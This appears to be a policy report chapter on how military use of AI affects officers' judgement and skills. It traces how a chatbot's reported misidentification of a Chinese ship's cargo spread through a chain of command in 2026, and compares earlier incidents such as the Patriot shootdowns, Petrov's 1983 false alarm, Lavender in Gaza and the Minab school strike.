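Some military writers fear that officers will lose other abilities besides reading images. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, said in Patrick Tucker's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Defense One, March 2026) that if you use AI more, you will "use your brain in a different way". He wanted users to remain able to criticise what AI shows them. Tucker found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them. Emelia Probasco, who led the review of military AI products described earlier, discussed AI's effect on human judgement in an August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, listed as CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*.

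The concern is most serious for officers who are still learning. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) draws on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. This ability is partly talent, but officers develop it through education, experience and practice in making their own judgements. If AI makes those judgements for them, they may never develop this ability.

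Suppose a captain has to draft three plans for taking a bridge. She works out how long the vehicles will need on one narrow road but forgets the fuel, and a major points out the omission. After drafting dozens of such plans, she notices almost at once when one leaves out fuel. A captain who receives three finished plans from an AI may choose well among them, but she has had less practice at finding what they leave out.

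AI is already doing some military staff planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that was assigned to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Military Strategy Magazine reports that some researchers think the staff structure armies inherited from Napoleon's time may no longer be valid. If armies respond by cutting junior staff posts, they will also lose some of the places where future commanders learn to plan.

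Nobody has yet shown that AI has made officers worse at commanding. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue mainly from theory, and the closest experimental evidence is about students and programmers learning something new. That evidence applies better to a lieutenant who is still learning to plan than to a general who learned before AI arrived. If AI does weaken lieutenants' skills, the damage could take a long time to appear, because today's lieutenants will not command battalions for many years. By then, the force may have few officers left who could teach the skill.

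AI could also give junior officers more practice. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation. Similarly, the captain could draft her own plan and let the AI look for the missing fuel. If the AI's criticism was sound, she would get more feedback than a busy major has time to give.

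### Which old skills a force can do without

Armed forces have given up skills before without becoming worse at fighting. Few gunners still calculate a shell's path by hand, and few soldiers can find their way by the stars. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* acknowledges that pooled evidence from earlier technologies mostly contradicts fears of deskilling. If AI saves a commander an hour of matching munitions to targets, she could spend that hour deciding whether a strike is worth making. Kahn describes this benefit too, but says it would happen "in a perfect world".

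One reason for doubt is that people may have less work to move up to. Fan points out that when earlier machines took over simpler mental work, schools responded by teaching harder kinds, but people can now hand much of the harder work to AI as well. In a dataset of about 575,000 student conversations with a chatbot, students most often handed over creating and analysing.

Forces may also use the time AI saves to pursue more targets instead of making better decisions. A former senior official told Defense One that in every conflict, the pressure to find new targets grows once forces have worked through their first list.

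Whether a force can safely drop a skill depends largely on whether people who lack that skill could still catch the AI's errors. The table applies this test to five kinds of work.

| Work the machine does | How a person could catch an error | Does this need the skill the machine replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a shell's path | Compare a second computer's answer, or watch where a test shot lands | No |
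| Finding a position by satellite | Compare the map with nearby landmarks | Not star navigation, but it does need map reading |
| Identifying a vehicle in an image | Examine the image | Yes |
| Summarising captured orders | Read the orders and judge what matters | Yes |
| Drafting a course of action | Work out whether the forces could carry it out | Yes |

Soldiers can lose some of the skills a technology replaces and still catch its errors, but they need to keep others. They can notice that a satellite receiver has placed them on the wrong side of a river without knowing how to navigate by the stars, but not without knowing how to read a map. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* warns that skills in navigation, observation and decision-making all decay when people leave these tasks to technology for long periods, and that these skills often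 fail under stress.

In the last three cases, the person checks the AI by redoing at least part of its work. Separate evidence can sometimes replace the skill this requires, as when a patrol sees the supposed launcher up close. But patrols cannot visit every target, and they cannot confirm that a plan will work before it is carried out.

At least one person who sees the raw material needs the relevant skill and enough time to use it. A commander can manage without reading satellite images, for example, if the analyst can read them. Scheduled practice without AI may preserve the skill in people who already have it. New analysts and staff officers first have to learn it, which may mean doing a lot of work by hand that the AI could do faster.

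## How one AI error passes through a chain of command

If the analyst who sees the raw material misses an AI's error, her superiors have to catch it, usually without seeing that material. In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship before anyone caught an AI's error.

### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that alarmed the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces made plans to intercept the ship.

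Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and learned that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's guess about how China would have reacted.

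*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of how the analyst used AI. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) when it identified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports.

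CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a public product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Boniello, 2026, *Shock Report Reveals US Military Almost Engaged Chinese Ship*). Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that it is also unclear exactly how the analyst got from the chatbot to the conclusion, or what led officials to the error. Without the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the components, misread an ambiguous entry, or offered a guess that the analyst then wrote up as a fact, in which case the failure would be mostly human.

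Officials have said little in public. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times reported that US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed. The senators also wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

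In late October, senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, including rules on keeping AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The request is not known to concern the ship, but any investigation of the ship would depend on such documents.

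### The analyst accepts the answer

The error would have been easiest to stop at the analyst's desk. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest might have taken minutes, and no aircraft would have taken off.

This check is hard because the answer drew on both public sources and intercepts. The analyst would have to find each item and judge what it adds, which is the work they had just given the chatbot. Many valves, alloys and machine parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, so an analyst without training in the subject could read the right line of a manifest and still miss the mistake. In wartime, the analyst also has other questions to answer.

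Fear of blame also encourages analysts to pass the finding on. Suppose an analyst thinks that withholding a true warning about nuclear components would be 20 times as bad as forwarding a false one. The analyst should then forward any warning with more than about a 5% chance of being true (1 in 21). This policy is reasonable only if each warning includes its probability, because a reader who mistakes a 5% chance for a 95% one will send out the boarding party.

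Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It may well be one, but the known facts are also consistent with the analyst having checked the answer and misread an ambiguous entry. To show that the AI made the analyst's decision worse, an investigator would also need to know what the analyst would have concluded without it.

### The written report loses its source and its doubts

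Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers did not explain the uncertainty behind their data or even ask where the data came from. With AI, she said, it is much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what is behind it.

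A report that leaves out doubts can state a claim as fact even when it is more likely false than true. Suppose a chatbot's conclusion depends on three steps: an 80% chance that it identified an item on a manifest correctly, an 80% chance that an item of that kind is suitable for nuclear work, and a 70% chance that the buyer wants it for weapons. Each step is likely, but the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%. The report might still say "the vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme", with no mention of uncertainty.

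In the ship case, the second use of AI may have made this worse. Language models are good at turning rough notes into confident official prose, but they can easily drop a "possibly" when they do. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer or the finished report, so it isn't known whether the answer included such a qualifier. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such reports learn to treat the format as a sign that someone has done the usual work.

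Stating any doubts about the cargo's identification should have been part of the usual work. Under the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, US intelligence analysts are supposed to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. A supervisor who followed those standards would have asked who identified the cargo, and how. On learning that a chatbot had done it, someone would probably have gone back to the manifest.

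But the supervisor has other reports to release and may check mainly the format, classification and grammar. The standard form may have no box for saying that an AI made the identification, and an analyst who mentions it anyway risks having the report rejected. Reports also often disguise a source to protect it, so a reader used to vague sourcing cannot easily tell whether a report has a hidden source or none at all.

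Different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying what the systems produce, according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, anticipated part of this problem a year before CNN's story. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warned that output from generative AI can shape wider assessments without anyone attributing it, so leaders in a nuclear crisis may not know that AI has influenced their view of events. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. If that rule covered only planning for nuclear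 strikes, it would not have applied to the ship report, even though the report concerned nuclear components and a ship from a nuclear-armed state.

### Other offices repeat it

Once a report circulates, other headquarters copy it into their daily summaries and briefings. A commander may then hear the same claim from three offices and think that three offices have confirmed it. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting.

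Suppose an officer starts with even odds that a claim is true, and a report like this is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or more than 98%. But if three offices repeat the same report, the repetition adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%.

The news coverage of the ship works the same way. Maritime trade sites, newspapers in Israel and Singapore, and technology sites all carried the story, but their accounts trace back to CNN and its four sources. Details also changed. CNN wrote that officials discovered the problem in a report by a special operations command analyst. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reported that an analyst at that command discovered it. Someone who read only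 the second version could conclude that the analyst's own unit had caught the mistake.

A duty officer could expose the copying by calling the office that wrote the report and asking what the claim is based on, but has reasons not to. The claim is urgent, standing procedure is to pass urgent items up quickly, and the office's staff may be asleep in another time zone. If the sourcing is classified above the officer's clearance, nobody can answer the question. A junior officer in one command may also hesitate to tell a special operations headquarters that its intelligence looks poorly supported.

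AI could make circular reporting harder to spot. An officer who wants to check a report might ask a second chatbot, which searches the same classified files, finds the first report and cites it as evidence. The answer would be worded differently, so it would look like a separate assessment. Corrections may also spread less easily than alarms. Investigators of the strike on a school at Minab, Iran, found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

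According to CNN, the report about the ship circulated within the military, and the military acted on it. It isn't known how many offices repeated the claim.

### The staff plan around it

When planning starts, the question changes from whether the ship is carrying nuclear components to how to board it. One officer finds aircraft, another works out when the ship will be within reach, and a lawyer considers whether the boarding would be lawful, assuming the report is right about the cargo. They can all do their jobs well without anyone checking the manifest.

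To guard against this, US planning doctrine says that staffs are supposed to list the assumptions a plan depends on and keep testing them. This safeguard doesn't apply to anything the plan treats as fact. Staff would have to keep checking an assumption that "the ship may be carrying components". But if the written report has already dropped the uncertainty, and the plan therefore says "the ship is carrying components", standing procedure doesn't require anyone to keep checking.

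Objecting also becomes harder as the operation proceeds. At the start, a captain who doubts the report can ask for a day to check it. Once aircraft are burning fuel and the ship is nearing the edge of the area, the captain has to ask a colonel to hold an operation that several headquarters have already approved, with only a doubt as the reason. If the captain is wrong, everyone will know that the captain's objection let the ship go.

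An operation may not stop at once even when someone sees direct evidence of a mistake. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, a legal officer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as an enemy missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. This was not an AI case, and confusion may explain the delay better than deference to rank.

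### The commander receives one option

By the time the plan reaches the commander, he or she may be choosing only between boarding the ship and letting nuclear components get away. The military could also have shadowed the ship, asked for an inspection at its next port, or had a second team spend an hour checking the manifest. It is unclear from CNN's account whether anyone offered these options.

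Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, shares Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worry that software can determine the options before anyone starts choosing. In what he calls the "triage trap", the commander never sees what the software filters out. Talbert argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that command doctrine sets out who may decide but assumes that the person deciding can see the alternatives.

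Talbert argues that this is different from automation bias. Suppose an image tool finds three buildings that could be an enemy headquarters and recommends one. If the commander sees all three and picks one because the tool recommended it, that may be automation bias. If the tool shows only the recommended building, the commander may judge everything on the screen correctly and still strike the wrong building.

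The remedies differ too. Suppose the right building is on the tool's shortlist 90% of the time, and the commander picks it 80% of the time when it is there. The commander is right in 72% of cases. Training in scepticism might raise the 80% towards 100%, but cannot raise the 72% above 90%. Recovering the other 10% requires a change to what the software shows, or somebody who looks outside it. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when systems must show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in their outputs, even if this takes longer.

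Talbert gives an example from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a particular person, who left by a side exit with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera low priority and promoted better matches from other cameras. Nobody had a reason to check the side-exit footage until a sensor outside the system suggested that he had left. An analyst then rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk.

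Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Staff officers have always cut 40 possibilities down to three, because a commander who had to consider all 40 could not reach a decision. A good tool could also give a commander a fourth option when a tired staff had thought of only three. Talbert's argument is strongest where the software filters options faster than anyone can check its work and the staff no longer know what it left out.

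The ship case fits his description only in part. Based on what CNN's sources have said, a chatbot identified the cargo and helped write the report, but people drew up the plan. The competing explanation, that the cargo was something else, seems to have been lost. A commander can bring it back by asking what else the cargo could be and who has checked.

According to Talbert, evaluation criteria, command climate and career risk discourage commanders from asking, as does the pressure to act quickly, since slowness can be fatal against a strong enemy. He calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He also proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first give one sentence on why the target qualifies now. This might have changed little for the ship, because "It is carrying nuclear weapons components and will soon be out of reach" is a clear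 and persuasive reason even though it rests on a false report.

### Why more reviewers may add little

An armed force that learns of such a case may add another approval step. The extra step helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If three reviewers work independently, an error gets past all of them with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

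Now suppose that each still catches 60% overall, but there is a shared blind spot. For 30% of errors, nothing in the report gives the error away, and all three reviewers read only the report. Their catches must all come from the other 70% of errors, so they catch 0.60/0.70 of those, or about 86%, and miss one in seven. The share that passes all three is:

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ = 0.302

So about 30% of errors get through, nearly five times as many as with independent reviewers. More reviewers hardly improve on that.

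| Number of reviewers | Errors that pass if reviewers are independent | Errors that pass with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 30.0% |

In this example, a mediocre reviewer with her own source helps much more than a good one who reads the same report as everyone else. If the third reviewer checks the manifest instead of reading the report, and catches 60% of errors of every kind, the share of errors that pass falls from 30.2% to 12.6%. If she catches only 40%, it falls to 18.9%.

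The blind spot also makes approvals misleading. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error, and reviewers never reject a sound report. A commander who sees three approvals and assumes they are independent will put the chance of an error at about 1 in 140. With the shared blind spot, the actual chance is about 1 in 31.

The 30% is only an illustration, and the real figure would vary with the task. The reviewers' knowledge may also overlap less neatly than this, since one of them may happen to know the shipping company or the port. However, the calculation assumes that each reviewer tries as hard as she would alone, and people who know that two colleagues are also checking may try less.

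An enemy who can find the blind spot can cause errors there deliberately. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. The side that was deceived reportedly lost about half its strength. If three reviewers all rely on one tool, an enemy who can fool the tool doesn't have to fool each reviewer separately.

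Giving these jobs to different people does not fix this by itself. In US practice, as Talbert notes, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. But if the commander knows only what the analyst wrote, they both rely on the same source. In the ship case, the error was finally caught when someone checked what the report was based on. That is some evidence in favour of human review, but the stakes were unusual. A plan to board a Chinese ship is likely to make somebody nervous enough to check, whereas the four-hundredth truck on a target list probably isn't.

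### Why commanders seldom learn whether they were right

If the boarding had gone ahead, the team would probably have learned within hours what was in the hold. After most decisions to use force, it is much harder to find out what was there. A strike can destroy the evidence along with the target, and the enemy may control the site. Even if an intelligence unit works it out months later, the finding may be too secret to share with the officer who gave the order, or that officer may have moved to another post.

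Official reviews often examine whether staff followed procedure rather than whether they judged the target correctly. By May 2026, US forces had struck nearly 60 small boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that they said were smuggling drugs, killing nearly 200 people. That month, about eight months after the campaign began, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military had followed its six-phase targeting process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). A finding that staff completed all six phases would not show a commander whether a particular boat was carrying drugs. AI isn't known to have played a part in these strikes, but the feedback would be just as limited if it had.

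The Defense Department may be losing people who could tell commanders when a target was wrong. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about an inspector general's evaluation of the department's work on civilian harm, members of Congress led by Crow and Warren said that people across the department had "left their positions". With fewer staff to investigate harm, commanders would learn of fewer targeting mistakes.

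Partial feedback can falsely reassure a commander. Suppose he approves 200 strikes during a tour and 20 of them hit the wrong target. If he learns the outcome of only ten strikes, chosen at random, there is about a one in three chance that all ten hit the right target. In that case he has heard of no errors and has no reason to trust the software less. The experiments on carry-over also suggest that people who never see the right answer have little evidence to counter a tool's consistent mistakes.

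A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good. A commander who orders a strike when there is a 45% chance that the target is a launcher may turn out to be right by luck. Another who holds fire on the same evidence may be blamed if the launcher fires. If a force records only outcomes and not what commanders knew at the time, it can reward the wrong officer.

### How approvals become data

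When nobody knows the outcome, a force may treat approval of an AI's output as proof that the output was correct. This can happen when the force retrains a tool on labels that analysts have approved, as in the earlier fuel truck example. Approvals can also feed back into the system without retraining.

A report that passes review goes into the files that chatbots search. Suppose these files include a false report that a ship carried nuclear components, and six months later an analyst asks a chatbot about another ship from the same company. The chatbot cites the false report as official intelligence about a sister ship, which makes the new finding look better supported than the first one was.

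Withdrawing the report helps only if the withdrawal reaches every copy. If ten offices have pasted the claim into their own summaries, and each has a 90% chance of correcting its copy, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. It isn't known what happened to the copies of the report on the Chinese ship.

Unnoticed errors make a tool look more accurate to its user, and they also raise the approval rate that its managers see. If the managers then cut the time allowed for checking, the rate will probably rise further.

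Shanahan warns that unnoticed errors and trust in machines can together produce feedback loops that distort what decision-makers see. He is writing about nuclear crises and does not discuss approvals being fed back as data, and no armed force has published figures on how often this happens. A force could limit the problem by storing each approval separately from the outcome and marking the outcome as confirmed, refuted or unknown. For most targets the outcome would be unknown, and neither the software nor its managers should count that as a success.

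## What four military incidents do and do not show

Outsiders do sometimes learn whether a machine's output was right, and four such incidents come up repeatedly in arguments about military automation. The same four questions apply to each: what the machine got wrong, what its users could have known, whether they judged worse than they would have without it, and what else could explain the outcome. The incidents of 1983 and 2003 involved older automation that followed fixed rules, not modern AI, so they are much weaker evidence about today's software than about how people treat machines.

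### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In 2003 its software classified each object it tracked using rules that engineers had written about features such as speed and flight path. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

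On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence.

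The crew had few ways to check the software's classification because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they relied on a neighbouring battery to relay messages. They could have waited, and the board thought the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was risky, since a real missile might have killed them, and their training had prepared them to recognise threats but not false alarms. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile also covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

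It is hard to say whether the crew would have judged better unaided. Without Patriot they would have seen nothing, because it supplied the radar picture as well as the label. The useful comparison is with a crew that saw the same track unlabelled, but there was no such crew. They would still have seen a fast track coming towards them with no friendly signal.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military autonomy, Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado so that nobody would fire too hastily. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it launched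 as soon as the crew obeyed. On this account, people believed the false track enough to prepare for it, but nobody at that moment decided to shoot. Teaching the crew to doubt the software's label might have helped less than making sure everyone knew which mode the battery was in.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

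Suppose the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that had trained mainly on simulated attacks, in which almost every alarm was real, would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army automated the system without working out what would be left for the operators to do, and that everyone from developers to crews trusted it too readily. Tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but the Army did little about it. Hawley also criticises training that relied on routine drills. He thinks supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a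 manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise the unusual case in which the system is wrong.

On Hawley's analysis, the shootdowns are good evidence of misplaced trust, although crews seem to have got much of that trust from the Army rather than from watching the system succeed. They are poor evidence of skill loss because, if Hawley is right, many operators never had the expertise to doubt the software and so had little skill to lose.

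### Why Petrov doubted the missile warning

Keating suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop are presumably picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his headquarters that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

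Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt in later interviews, including one with the BBC in 2013. He had expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. The warning had also passed nearly 30 verification steps so quickly that he was suspicious. Operators of other sensors told him they saw no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer.

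A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm from the new system was 1 in 1,000. A warning would then be false about 99 times in 100. Now suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would open with as few as five missiles, while false alarms were always that small. A five-missile warning would then be false about 9,999 times in 10,000. Petrov was far less sure that the warning was false, and told the BBC he had thought the odds were about even.

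Petrov's background probably helped. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes him as an engineer who had helped write the system's manual and only occasionally served as duty officer. Petrov pointed out that he had a civilian education, whereas his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought it was lucky he was on duty that night.

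The warning system was badly wrong but did not lead Petrov into the wrong decision, so his case is a counterexample to any suggestion that people always defer to a machine that reports high confidence. He had an expectation, independent of the system, of what a real attack would look like, and he knew enough about the system to imagine it failing. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less of both advantages, and they believed a missile was coming for them personally.

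Still, a single correct guess is weak evidence of good judgement. If the missiles had been real, historians might now describe Petrov as an officer who ignored an accurate warning because he disliked a new computer, and they could fairly call that algorithm aversion. His superiors did not reward him, and they reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook properly, so the next duty officer had little encouragement to question a warning as he had.

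### Claims about Lavender in Gaza

The third incident is a series of decisions, and the two sides disagree about the basic facts. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

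Summarising the investigation, Keating writes that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The officers said this figure came from a manual check of several hundred people Lavender had marked. The army then let personnel adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

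The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. The IDF said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the criteria in international law and IDF directives. Six officers described similar practices, which is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous, and nobody has published records showing how long the reviews lasted or what the reviewers looked at.

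If the officers are right, the review could have caught very few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, ten of whom are women. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch those ten and approve the other 90. To find the rest, the reviewer would have to read the intelligence on each person. If that took an hour per person, reviewing all 1,000 would take 1,000 hours, compared with under six hours at 20 seconds each.

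The short reviews would not necessarily show automation bias, though. According to the officers, their commanders knew about the error rate, accepted it and told them they did not need to look further. An officer with perfectly calibrated trust in Lavender could have followed those instructions and approved the same wrong targets. Some remarks also suggest a psychological effect. One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier".

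The officers also blamed civilian deaths on decisions that would have caused them even if Lavender had identified everyone correctly. They said the army had allowed strikes on low-ranking militants, often by bombing family homes, even when it expected a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

There is also no good comparison with unaided judgement. According to the officers, staff before the war spent much longer investigating a far smaller number of senior commanders. Lavender was used for a different task, with looser rules and a demand for many more targets, so the change in review time cannot be attributed to the software alone.

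### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. Early reports gave at least 175 deaths. In April an Iranian prosecutor revised the official toll from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old foetus. In a July letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators used the higher toll and wrote that, if true, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

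#### What investigators have found

Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was a targeting mistake based on outdated data.

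An officer from outside US Central Command, which ran the war, submitted the full report in April, and the command then held on to it, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official countered that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. President Trump told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us." In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

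#### How a school stayed on a target list

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, there were three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military site when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites one person who said the building had been identified as a factory.

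In 2019 an analyst flagged the change in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody updated the entry.

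Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams's account of CNN's reporting, the warnings included a message that the targets "needed to be re-vetted".

If this is accurate, part of the failure was nearly the opposite of an omission error, because the databases gave a warning and commanders overrode it to save time. More scepticism towards machines would not have corrected that.

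#### The dispute over Maven

Reports conflict on what AI contributed. The Washington Post reported that Maven, the targeting platform, suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Neither account establishes that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this one had not already been on a list.

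Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say human analysts missed both changes in the satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. But the article dates from March and relies on former officials and people who knew about aspects of the campaign, so its evidence is weaker than its headline suggests.

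The two sides may be describing different stages of the targeting process. People could have miscoded the building years earlier, and Maven could then have ranked it or helped schedule the strike with the wrong code still in place. In that case Maven passed on a human error, and it may also have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the rest of that process. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, in a barrage that Maven enabled, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites.

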